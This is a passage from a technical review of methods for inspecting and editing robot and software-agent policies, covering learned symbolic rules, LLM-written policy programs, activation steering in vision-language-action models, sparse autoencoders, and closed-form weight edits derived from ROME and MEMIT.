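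Reading the automaton wouldn't reveal it either, because picking up before placing is the right order. It can help to add an arrow that makes the robot put the cube down and grasp it again if the grip is crooked. This needs no training if the robot already has those skills, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the robot has to be able to detect a crooked grip. Another option is to train the placing skill from the states in which the picking skill actually ends. That makes this sequence more reliable, but it gives up part of the benefit of separate skills, because a new way of picking up the cube may require retraining the placing skill.

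### Building rules out of simpler rules

An automaton treats a concept such as "packed" as given. Inductive logic programming learns definitions of concepts from examples, by searching for rules that imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, applied it to a simulated robot that builds towers from blocks. It learned three sets of rules in order:

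- Stone blocks belong at level 1, brick at level 2 and glass at level 3.
- A list of blocks is a tower starting at some level if the first block belongs at that level and the remaining blocks, if any, form a tower starting at the next level up.
- Towers may stand only at certain places relative to a central square.

The definition of a tower uses the rules about materials and is recursive, so it covers towers of any height, as long as there is a material for each level.

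Borys and Stepanova tested this by leaving wood out of the training towers, which were two or three blocks high. They then added by hand a rule that wood belongs at level 4 and asked for a four-block tower. A planner using the edited rules could build it with new blocks and at sites that had been closed during training. The edit was small because of how these rules combine. A single line about wood affects every tall tower, so the tower definition needed no change.

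Getting all three sets of rules exactly right took 243 examples on average, 166 of them for the tower definition. Picking informative examples by hand reduced the total to 77. The planner could sometimes reach its goal even with imperfect rules, so a successful build does not prove that the rules are correct.

People first had to choose which concepts the system would learn and in what order, supply the vocabulary for the definitions, and enter each block's material as a fact. The search can take too long or fail if the vocabulary is large, and it cannot work directly with continuous measurements. Borys and Stepanova also left out the robot's movements, so their results concern what to build, not how to move the arm.

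### Policies written by language models

A language model can take over much of this preparation, because it already has a vocabulary for ordinary tasks and can turn it into code. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people without technical training teach a simulated racing car by combining instructions with demonstrations. From an instruction such as "slow down before turns", a language model writes a small network in which every part has a name and a purpose, such as representing the distance to the next corner or the desired speed. Training on the demonstrations then sets the weights.

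In a study with 34 people, half used InterPReT and half taught an ordinary neural network with demonstrations alone. On the track used for teaching, the two groups' cars were about equally fast, averaging 51.5 and 49.6. On new tracks, InterPReT's cars were faster by 8.1 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 14.4), although their teachers had used 44% less demonstration data. The advantage came from combining the instructions with the structure, since the cars did worse when Zhu and colleagues removed either one and trained on the same demonstrations.

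Some participants used variable names from the program's summary in their next instruction, for example to define a straight road as one where "border" is below 0.4. This is close to editing, but after each new instruction the language model rewrites the structure and training sets all the weights again, so InterPReT isn't direct editing as defined here. It also can't follow an instruction that goes beyond the demonstrations. If someone drives slowly while telling the car to go fast, it learns to treat that slow speed as fast. Having a summary to read didn't help people much in predicting the car's behaviour. Their expectations for new tracks were not significantly higher than the other group's, although their cars did better there.

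Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, used neither demonstrations nor a human teacher. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of simulators and had it write a policy for each task. In 16 tasks, the agent could test and revise its programs. The finished programs ran without a language model and beat a standard reinforcement learning method in 15 of those 16 tasks, usually with far less experience. In one maze with a locked door, the agent reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a method that learns its own model of the environment.

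Many of the rules are easy to follow. In one simulated battle, long-range units retreat when a hand-to-hand fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if they have just fired. The short-range units all rank the visible enemies by the same formula, so they tend to attack the same target without communicating. In a walking task, the robot fell because its body moved ahead of its supporting foot. The agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules so the robot would switch legs sooner. In the next illustrated run, the robot stayed upright to the end.

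When Zhang and colleagues withheld the simulator's source code in the same 16 tasks, the average result was worse in eight, better in three and the same in five, and most differences were small. The source code mattered much more when the agent had only recorded data and few complete examples. On one set of kitchen recordings, the programs scored 96 with the source code and 41 without it.

Precise continuous control remained a weakness. Using recorded data from simulated running and walking robots, the programs averaged 60, compared with 81 for the best conventional method. On tasks with a robotic hand, they averaged 17, compared with 35 for simply imitating the recordings. Reading a program also doesn't always explain the robot's behavior. For one running robot, the agent wrote a kernel regression, which calculates an action from the state's similarity to recorded states, so the code alone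 doesn't show when the robot will bend its knee.

### Replacing an agent with a program

A similar approach can make software agents cheaper and more consistent. An agent that operates a computer usually calls a large model before every click, even if it has filled in the same form many times. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns one of the agent's runs into a program. Ordinary code handles the parts that stay the same, such as the order of steps, loops and keyboard shortcuts. The program calls a model only for things that depend on the screen, such as finding the "Submit" button or checking whether a menu is open.

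The first version of the program often fails. Two automatic judges then look for the first wrong step and check the computer's final state. The original agent continues from the point of failure, and a coding model uses the agent's actions to revise the program. This repeats until the program passes or reaches the attempt limit.

Suh and colleagues measured how often a task succeeded in one run and how often it succeeded in all of three runs. The distinction is important for routine work. An agent with an 80% chance on every task succeeds three times in a row on only 51% of them, whereas a program that always completes 80% of the tasks and never the rest still scores 80%. The results on two sets of desktop tasks, one of them with scientific software, were:

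| Tasks and model | Agent, one run | Agent, all three | Program, one run | Program, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

On OSWorld the programs succeeded slightly less often in a single run, but their success rate fell much less when they had to succeed in every run. Code alone doesn't make a policy correct. Programs that Suh's group converted from the agent's runs and never revised were also consistent, but they scored 3.3 to 33.1 points lower over three runs.

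A run of the program cost a cent or less, which is 15 to 217 times cheaper than the agent. If building the program costs C, the agent costs c_A per run and the program c_P, the program pays for itself after

$$n^* = \frac{C}{c_A - c_P}$$

runs. On ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra, these were $2.03, 8.1 cents and 0.54 cents, so the program paid for itself after 27 runs. The most favourable setting needed only about three. For a task that someone does once, the agent is still cheaper.

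The programs can also fail when the task changes. Suh's group built programs using variations of a task, then tested them on the original. The programs succeeded in all three runs on 55% of tasks where the variations had changed details such as dates or file names, and on 60% where the variations had changed the starting state. Programs that read the changing details from the request did much better than those that kept values from training. Leftover values such as dates are easy to find and correct because they are visible in the code.

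Size was again a problem on long tasks. For tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour on average, the agent's runs averaged 158 steps and the resulting programs averaged 970 lines. These programs succeeded in all three runs on 16.8% of tasks, compared with 22.4% for the agent. Suh and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost in the conversion, because the program has to recompute every value that the agent read from the screen.

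The hand-over problem also appears on computers, since a correct step can do damage if the wrong window is open. Suh's group therefore had a vision-language model check each action that would change something. They ran correct programs from unexpected starting states, which produced 24 actions that the check should have stopped. One model let 17 through and another let 6 through. But the stricter model interrupted 9% to 25% of correct runs, compared with at most 8% for the other.

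### When the input to a rule is wrong

A rule such as "lower the gripper when it is above the cube" is only as good as the robot's estimate of where the cube is. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), for example, the Python program that controlled a simulated robot arm also located objects in the camera image. After each attempt, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code looked at images and a log of the attempt, then rewrote the program. The method used no demonstrations or training.

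Two tasks went quickly. Lifting a cube took three rewrites, one of which stopped the gripper from pressing down while it closed. For putting a can in a bin, the program had two faults, both in perception. It looked for a silver can, but the can appeared red in the camera image. After the agent corrected this, the arm went to the wrong place because a small red marker on the bin shifted the average position of the red pixels. Once the program used only the largest red area, the arm succeeded in 20 out of 20 further trials.

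Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions:

| Version | Main change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Movement rules only | 0% |
| 7–8 | Corrected a sign in the camera formula | 33% |
| 9 | Corrected the camera's axes | 45% |
| 10 | Calibrated vision | 70% |
| 20 | Retried failed grasps and fixed the target's position before placing | 91% |

The task allowed an error of about 2 cm, but the program misjudged the cubes' positions by 5 to 8 cm. No change to the movement rules could make up for that. The agent could find the cause because the perception code was as readable as the movement rules. If a neural network had located the cubes, the agent could have seen that the positions were wrong but would have had no faulty line of code to correct.

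The remaining 9% of stacking attempts failed because the gripper's fingers pushed the lower cube out of place. The agent correctly identified this cause but never found a way around it, although Kumar thinks one probably exists, such as letting go from slightly higher up. The results also depend on the agent, as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 failed to produce a working program for any of the three tasks.

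Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between diagnosing a failure and fixing it when they changed their programs' view of the maze. In four maze tasks, programs written for a view of 7 × 7 squares always succeeded. With a view of 5 × 5 squares or the whole maze, they succeeded only 0–11% of the time because they misread the new observations. Revising the code once, without any trial runs, restored success to 99–100%.

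The programs for the simulated battles were harder to repair. In one battle, the program won 85% of the time with its normal range of sight and 4% with a shorter one. The program could still read the observations, whose format hadn't changed, but its tactics no longer worked. A revision lowered the win rate to 2%. Networks trained with the shorter range won 95% of the time, so the units could still see enough to win, but the agent didn't find the right rules.

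## Changing activations while the policy runs

A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, but someone running it can read every activation and change it before the next layer uses it. Activation steering does this with a direction v, a list of numbers describing how a layer's activations h differ when the policy behaves in a certain way. While the policy runs, the editor replaces h with

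$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. If h is (0.8, 0.3), v is (0.1, −0.2) and α is 2, the next layer receives (1.0, −0.1). The weights don't change, so removing the push restores the original policy. The hard part is finding a direction that actually causes the behaviour, and then choosing a push that still suits the situation a second later.

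### The cheese vector

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that guides an agent through mazes. The network comes from the work on goal misgeneralization. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

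To find a direction for the cheese, Mini's group placed the agent at its starting position and ran the network on the same maze twice, with and without the cheese. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the two sets of activations at a layer about halfway through the network:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{maze without cheese})$$

They then tested the vector in 100 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network already detected the cheese and a stronger signal made no difference. A vector that weakens a behaviour when subtracted therefore may not strengthen it when added.

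Subtracting the vector often made the agent behave as it did with no cheese present. In a few mazes it behaved differently, so "the vector hides the cheese" is only an approximate explanation. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. This suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular location, not a general desire for cheese.

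The layer has 32,768 activations, arranged as 128 grids that roughly correspond to the maze. Eleven of these grids tracked the cheese. Setting one activation in one of them to 5.5 often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, although some places were hard to target. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than changing all eleven grids, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

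Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. In one illustrated maze, they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, and both edits had their usual effects.

### Finding directions in a robot policy

Computing the cheese vector required two scenes that differed in only one respect, and no such pair of images exists for "move faster". But VLAs are built on language models, so researchers can look for neurons associated with the word "fast".

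Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the fact that part of each layer adds up fixed vectors, one per neuron:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i m_i\,w_i$$

Neuron i contributes mᵢwᵢ to the output, and only the activation mᵢ depends on the input. The model's last step turns vectors like wᵢ into word probabilities, so applying that step directly to wᵢ gives the words that neuron i promotes. Häon's group picked neurons whose top words related to speed or height and held their activations at a constant c, which adds (c − mᵢ)wᵢ to the output for each neuron.

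In simulation, OpenVLA moved the arm 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons kept active than with the "slow" ones kept active. This compares the two edits with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed the original policy. Editing the "up" neurons in only the later layers had almost as much effect as editing them in all layers, while editing them in only the early layers had almost none.

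On a real arm running π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, steering neurons chosen for the word "low" produced the lowest movements, and steering those for "slow" produced the slowest. But the results for "high" and "fast" resembled the unsteered policy. Steering random neurons had little effect, which is evidence that the words help to find the right neurons. The speed test was limited because the unsteered policy moved the arm while Häon and colleagues recorded what the steered versions would have done. Their main results concern the movements, not whether the robot still completed its tasks.

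A linear probe uses examples of the behaviour instead of words. It is a formula that predicts some quantity from the activations:

$$\hat{\xi} = w\cdot h + b$$

Here ξ̂ might be the height of the gripper, and w and b come from fitting the formula to labelled recordings. The direction w is then a candidate for steering. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four VLAs. The probes explained 81% to 100% of the variance in the gripper's position. They did much worse at predicting the next movement, which is what someone editing a policy usually wants to change.

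### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated concepts, so holding it on can have side effects. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts without anyone naming them in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum reproduces h as closely as possible while nearly all the fᵢ are zero. With the settings in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), a layer with 1,024 activations would have 4,096 or 8,192 features, with at most 64 active at once. A person can look at when a feature is active, guess its meaning, and test the guess by adding more of dᵢ or removing it.

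An autoencoder can reproduce activations closely and still lose information the policy needs. In experiments by Grant and colleagues, π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time, each with its own set of activations. When they passed these sets through an autoencoder one by one, the policy succeeded 81% of the time. When they averaged the 50 sets first, success fell to 3%, even though the autoencoder explained more than 95% of the variance in the averages. The average doesn't distinguish approaching an object from gripping it. Averaging also cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, from 80% to 7%. The three other VLAs still worked with averaging, and one did much better with it.

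Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used sparse features to study a specific fault. A robot closes its gripper on empty air, then carries on as if it were holding the object. They scored each feature by its average peak activation in three kinds of episode:

$$s = \bar m_{\text{this fault}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar m_{\text{success}} + \bar m_{\text{other failure}}\big)$$

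Including other failures keeps the search from picking out features that are active in failures generally. A feature that averages 0.9 with this fault, 0.1 in successes and 0.3 in other failures scores 0.7. If it also averaged 0.9 in other failures, it would score only 0.4.

Lee's group then retrained the policy's weights to weaken the fault's features and strengthen those of success. On average, the fault became 21.7 percentage points less frequent and task success rose by 22.1 points. The features defined the training target, but the weights were changed by ordinary training, so this is neither activation steering nor a direct edit as defined here.

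### A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it

Suppose two activations in a layer are always equal in the recordings, but the policy's action depends only on the first. A probe that reads the second will predict the action perfectly, even though changing the second would not affect the action. Finding out which activation affects the action requires an intervention.

A policy can encode what kind of instruction it received without acting on it. From the later layers of each language-capable VLA, Grant's group could identify the kind of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Instructions mattered more when the scene allowed several tasks. On one such set of tasks, success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% without an instruction.

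Removing a single sparse feature also had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task pairs that Grant and colleagues tested, depending on the model. They think the policies store the same concept in several features. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more.

Grant's group got much more reliable effects by replacing activations entirely. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the task it had been given only 2.6% of the time. The recorded task determined the robot's behavior less often in two other VLAs, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

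Tests on a real arm suggest that these activations represent the target object's position. When the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl but the activations came from a recorded block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, the arm followed the inserted activations in 18 of 26 trials. Random changes of the same size to the activations produced the other task once in 48 trials. Grant and colleagues then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on whatever was there, even if the spot was empty.

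The activations did cause the movement, but they meant "go to this place" and not "pick up this object". Someone who labelled them with the name of the task would have had the wrong explanation, and would have found out only by moving the object. The part of the model that reads images and text seems a better place to change the goal. Edits there made four of five VLAs pursue the right task without any instruction. (Grant's group also describe work that blends the internal states of two tasks in π0 to run them in sequence.)

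### How hard to push

A fixed push adds the same amount whatever the robot is doing. Suppose a probe's reading should be between 10 and 12, but it is 2 in one situation and 8 in another. A push that adds 6 changes the readings to 8 and 14, which are both outside the range even though their average, 11, is inside it.

Buurmeijer and colleagues instead calculate the smallest push that brings each reading into range. If the reading ξ̂ is below the minimum, the push is

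$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

A matching formula applies to readings that are too high, and readings already in range get no push. For example, if w is (3, 4), the reading is 5 and the minimum is 10, then u is (0.6, 0.8). Adding u raises the reading by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which brings it to the minimum.

They compared this method with rewording the instruction and with Häon's word-based neurons, all on π0.5. The bottle task was simulated and had 100 runs per method. The others used a real arm and had 50. The table gives the share of runs with the wanted behaviour:

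| Wanted behaviour | Unsteered | Reworded | Word-based neurons | Smallest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The smallest change to the activations did best every time, while the word-based neurons made the bottle grasp much worse. But the formula guarantees only the probe's reading, and about a quarter of the grasps were still wrong. The blender and oven tests ended once the robot had handled an object, so they don't show whether it could finish the task.

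Simple limits on movement may not require changing the activations. Buurmeijer's group also tried to keep the arm below or above a certain height while it carried an object, and clipping the commands sent to the arm worked well. Steering is more useful when the goal, such as choosing a particular object, is hard to write as a limit on the arm's motion.

The probe's reading is still only an estimate of what the robot will do. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure the movement itself and adjust the push with a controller that engineers have long used for motors and heating:

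$$\alpha_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{\tau\le t} e_\tau + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The error e is the target minus the measured value. The first term responds to the current error, the second grows if the error persists, and the third reduces α when the error is already shrinking. Babu's group set the three constants to 4, 0.5 and 1. If the gripper is 0.3 m too low, was 0.4 m too low one step earlier, and its errors so far add up to 2, then α is 4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (0.3 − 0.4) = 2.1.

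They used α as the activation of ten neurons that Häon's method had linked to words for motion, and compared the controller with fixed values. They also trained a small network for each task to choose the values, with rewards for both steering and task success. The table gives their results for making OpenVLA move faster. The LIBERO columns are averages over its four suites, and BridgeData V2 is a separate set of pick-and-place tasks, also run in simulation:

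| Method | LIBERO speed (cm/s) | LIBERO success | BridgeData speed (cm/s) | BridgeData success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.2 | 71.4% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 5 | 14.4 | 71.6% | – | – |
| Fixed at 10 | 14.1 | 57.9% | – | – |
| Fixed at 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| Feedback controller | 14.3 | 72.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Trained network | 14.2 | 76.1% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

On BridgeData, feedback made the arm somewhat faster without the drop in success that a strong fixed push caused. On LIBERO, feedback preserved success but hardly changed the speed. A weak fixed push did just as well there, so the LIBERO results don't show an advantage for feedback. The same was true of height on LIBERO. One reason may be that the ten neurons came from a search for "down" as well as "up", and the controller gives them all the same value.

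The trained network had the highest success rates, but its reward included success, so it may have learned to help with the task itself. It is closer to Huang and colleagues' trained correction modules than to a direct edit.

### Pushes that produce impossible movements

Babu and colleagues' strongest fixed push was meant to speed up the arm, but on LIBERO it slowed the arm on average and nearly always made the task fail. In one of their height tests, a strong push made the arm lift a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into. A large push can create combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so the policy has not learned from them.

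The choice of which activations to change matters a lot, as work on drones shows. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy that flies eight small quadrotors through a room full of obstacles. One layer of the policy has 30 activations, with separate groups for the drone's own motion, its neighbours and the obstacles.

A classifier checks these activations at every step. If it predicts a collision several steps in a row, a second network estimates what the activations would be ten steps later on a collision course, and the policy receives those instead. The drone then reacts as if the collision were closer, so it turns away earlier. The method replaces activations instead of adding a fixed direction to them. Both added networks need training, but the policy itself stays the same.

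Das's group tested several versions in 2,600 simulated situations:

| Edit | Collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 5,623 |
| Neighbours and obstacles, predicted 10 steps ahead | 583 |
| The same, predicted 30 steps ahead | 60,547 |
| The drone's own motion as well, 10 steps ahead | 67,951 |
| Sparse features linked to unsafe behaviour | 2,896 |

Changing the activations that represent the drone's own motion made collisions twelve times as common as with no edit, because the policy's commands no longer matched how the drone was moving. An edit should make the policy represent the obstacle as closer without distorting its representation of the drone's speed. Das and colleagues think the sparse features did less well partly because some of them also carried information about the drone's motion.

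The drop to 583 probably overstates the benefit. Das's group included only situations in which the original policy had collided and made the simulator deterministic, so almost any disturbance would avoid some of those collisions. With one method, merely compressing and restoring the activations lowered the count to 3,355. But the best edit did far better, and it still reduced collisions substantially when the group put the random noise back.

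The share of drones that reached their goals safely rose only from 58% to 64%. No drone collided in 2,175 of the 2,600 situations, so at least 19% of all drones must have failed to reach their goals in situations without a collision. Das and colleagues also flew the edited policy on four real quadrotors, which avoided collisions in the demonstrated crossings. The two added networks have fewer than 10,000 weights and run on the drone's own processor.

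### Filtering activations instead of pushing them

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, don't add anything to the activations. Their method shrinks some directions and leaves others almost unchanged. It starts from about 15 attempts at a task, sorted into successes and failures. In each group, a direction in which the activations have variance λ gets a weight of

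$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \kappa}$$

where κ is a constant. Directions that vary a lot have weights near 1, and those that hardly vary have weights near 0. COAST then keeps what matters in successes *and not* in failures. If the two groups share the same main directions, the combined weight for each direction is

$$\mu_{\text{steer}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\mu_{\text{success}}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\mu_{\text{failure}}} - 1}$$

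A direction with a weight of 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures gets a combined weight, μ, of 0.82, while one with 0.9 in both gets only 0.10. Applying these combined weights in full could disrupt the policy, so COAST multiplies each direction by 1 − β + βμ, where β sets the strength. If β is 0.3, the first direction keeps 95% of its size and the second keeps 73%.

Miao's group compared COAST with the alternatives on new situations. The table gives average success for the version that uses one filter throughout. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks:

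| Policy and tasks | Unsteered | Fine-tuned on the same attempts | One direction added | Sparse features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ten long LIBERO tasks | 43% | 40% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 31% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 50% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion policy, RoboCasa | 32% | – | 36% | 42% | 45% |

The large gain on LIBERO needs cautious interpretation because Miao and colleagues stopped that policy's training early so that it would fail often enough to provide examples. Grant's group measured 86.0% on the same suite with a fully trained π0.5 and no steering. The gains of 16 points for GR00T and 13 points for the diffusion policy are more informative because those policies were fully trained. On three tasks with a real arm, COAST raised π0.5's average success rate by about 40 points, with 15 trials per task.

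Fine-tuning is a weak baseline here because 15 attempts are very little data. A more useful comparison is adding one direction, the difference between the average activations in successes and failures, which gained only 2 to 4 points on these tasks. Miao and colleagues found that the difference between success and failure occupied about 1% of the available dimensions, which is a small share but still more than one direction.

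Users can apply COAST without specifying what is going wrong. This makes it easy to use, but it also means that better scores are weak evidence for any particular explanation of the failures.

### Effects on other tasks

Most of these studies tested only the behaviour they steered. Häon's, Buurmeijer's and Babu's groups didn't check whether an edit for one task harmed performance on another. Das's group left out situations where the drones were already safe, because its classifier wrongly flags few such situations.

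Miao's group did apply filters made for one task to others, and they report that this often helped, especially when the two tasks failed in similar ways. But some of the numbers can't be right as they stand. One LIBERO task has an unsteered success rate of 60% and a listed gain of 80 points, so either the baseline was different or there is an error.

The results include only the two best borrowed filters for each of 17 tasks. For four of those tasks, the second-best filter lowered success by up to 20 points, so the remaining filters must have done at least as badly. A robot that switches between tasks would therefore need to switch filters too, or turn them off. That is simple if someone specifies the task, but harder if the robot has to infer the right filter from a free-form instruction.

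Lee's retrained policy can't be switched back this way, because the change is in its weights. Lee and colleagues therefore checked whether its earlier successes remained, and 89% did. Some of the other 11% may have been lost by chance, since Abbas and Seraj saw about a third of outcomes flip when they reran unchanged weights.

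## Computing a weight edit from an instruction that works

A weight edit changes only the policy's weights, so it doesn't require the extra code that activation steering needs alongside the policy. In November 2026, Abbas and Seraj computed such an edit without training, by copying what a robot policy's network does when it receives a clearer instruction.

Policies of this kind are often very sensitive to wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested a version of π0.5 that turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". If one wording works and another fails, the policy has the skill, and the failure probably comes from how the network processes the instruction.

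### Finding the misread words

Abbas and Seraj used the RoboLab simulator and a π0.5 policy that had never trained on their test tasks. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the policy usually dropped the cube early, and it succeeded in only 9 of 64 practice episodes. When the cube reached the bowl first, the policy finished the whole task about seven times in nine.

To find the cause, they took 21 recorded moments at which the policy had decided to let go too early. They fed each one back into the network with the same images, joint positions and starting noise, and changed only the instruction, so any change in the decision had to come from the words. When they gave the cube a different name, the policy still let go too early in all 21 cases. Moving the phrase "in the bowl" next to the cube's name reduced the early releases to between one and three.

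They think the policy attached "in the bowl" only to the banana, so it had no destination for the cube while holding it. The network's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, fit this interpretation. In one part of the network, the words for the destination gave a weight of 0.69 to the noun beside them and 0.02 to the first noun. The replays are better evidence, though, because they tested the effect of changing the wording.

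On 64 held-out seeds, the unedited policy succeeded 57 times with the more explicit instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl" and 13 times with the original. The edit was meant to make the network treat the original instruction like the explicit one.

### Keys, values and the smallest change

The vision-language model in π0.5 keeps a list of 2,048 numbers for each position in its input, where a position is a piece of text, a patch of an image or part of the robot's state. Each of its 18 layers adds something to every list. Part of each addition comes from a block that expands the list into 16,384 activations and multiplies them by a matrix W to get 2,048 numbers again. The edit changes W in the first 17 layers.

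A *key* is the row of 16,384 activations that enters W under the original wording, averaged over six recorded early releases. Each layer has 72 keys, 40 from text and robot-state positions that the two wordings share and 32 from regions of the two camera images. The matching *value* is what the layer adds at that position under the explicit wording, minus what it adds under the original. The goal is to find a change to the matrix, ΔW, such that kΔW = v for every key k and its value v.

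Many weight changes would produce the desired output. Suppose there is one key, (2, 1), and the output at that key should rise by 5. A change (a, b) must then satisfy 2a + b = 5. The candidates include (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1), whose squared sizes are 6.25, 25 and 5. The smallest change is (2, 1), which points in the same direction as the key. It doesn't affect the output for an input at right angles to the key, such as (1, −2), whereas (2.5, 0) would change that output by 2.5.

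The same reasoning works for many keys. Stack the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V. Any part of ΔW at right angles to all the keys makes the change larger without helping to produce V, so the smallest solution leaves it out. What remains is a combination of the keys, ΔW = KᵀA. Substituting this into KΔW = V gives A = (KKᵀ)⁻¹V. Abbas and Seraj add one more term:

$$\Delta W = K^{\top}\,(KK^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,V$$

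Setting λ above zero limits the weight change, which could otherwise be enormous when keys are nearly parallel. The formula then minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared size of the change, so it no longer produces every value exactly. Abbas and Seraj set λ to a thousandth of the keys' average squared length, so with a single key the edit would produce 99.9% of the intended value.

"Smallest" refers to the sum of the squared changes, not the number of weights changed. The edit alters about 450 million stored weights, or 13.4% of the policy, although in a typical layer its overall size is only 1.7% of the size of W. Coelho and Solowjow's edits are small in the number of weights changed, about 6,000.

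### The same formula in language models

The formula comes from work on changing facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They added noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its activations piece by piece to see which brought the answer back. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

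ROME treats the matrix W in one of these layers as a memory that maps a key, representing the subject, to a value, representing what the model associates with it. It edits W so that one key produces a new value, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. In tests that inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, the edit made the false answer more likely than the true one in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

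ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) present in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many at once. It assumes that the existing W is already the best fit to the old keys and values, then calculates the best fit to the old and new ones together. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R is the amount by which the old weights miss the new values. C₀ summarises the old keys, which Meng's group estimated from a sample of ordinary inputs. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, MEMIT produced the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) traces the difference between the methods to one choice: ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares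 compromise.

Replacing C₀ with λI and swapping rows for columns turns MEMIT's formula into Abbas and Seraj's. This loses some protection, because C₀ steers the change away from directions the model uses often, while λI treats every direction alike. Abbas and Seraj tried to add protection by including 160 keys from five other tasks, each with a value of zero. The resulting edit did about as well on practice seeds as the edit without those keys (24 of 32, compared with 25), but they had found no clear side effect for it to prevent.

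The more important difference is where the values come from. ROME and MEMIT search for them by gradient descent, adjusting a layer's output until the model gives the desired answer. Abbas and Seraj copy them from the same network running on a better instruction. This needs no gradients, but it only works if someone has found a better instruction.

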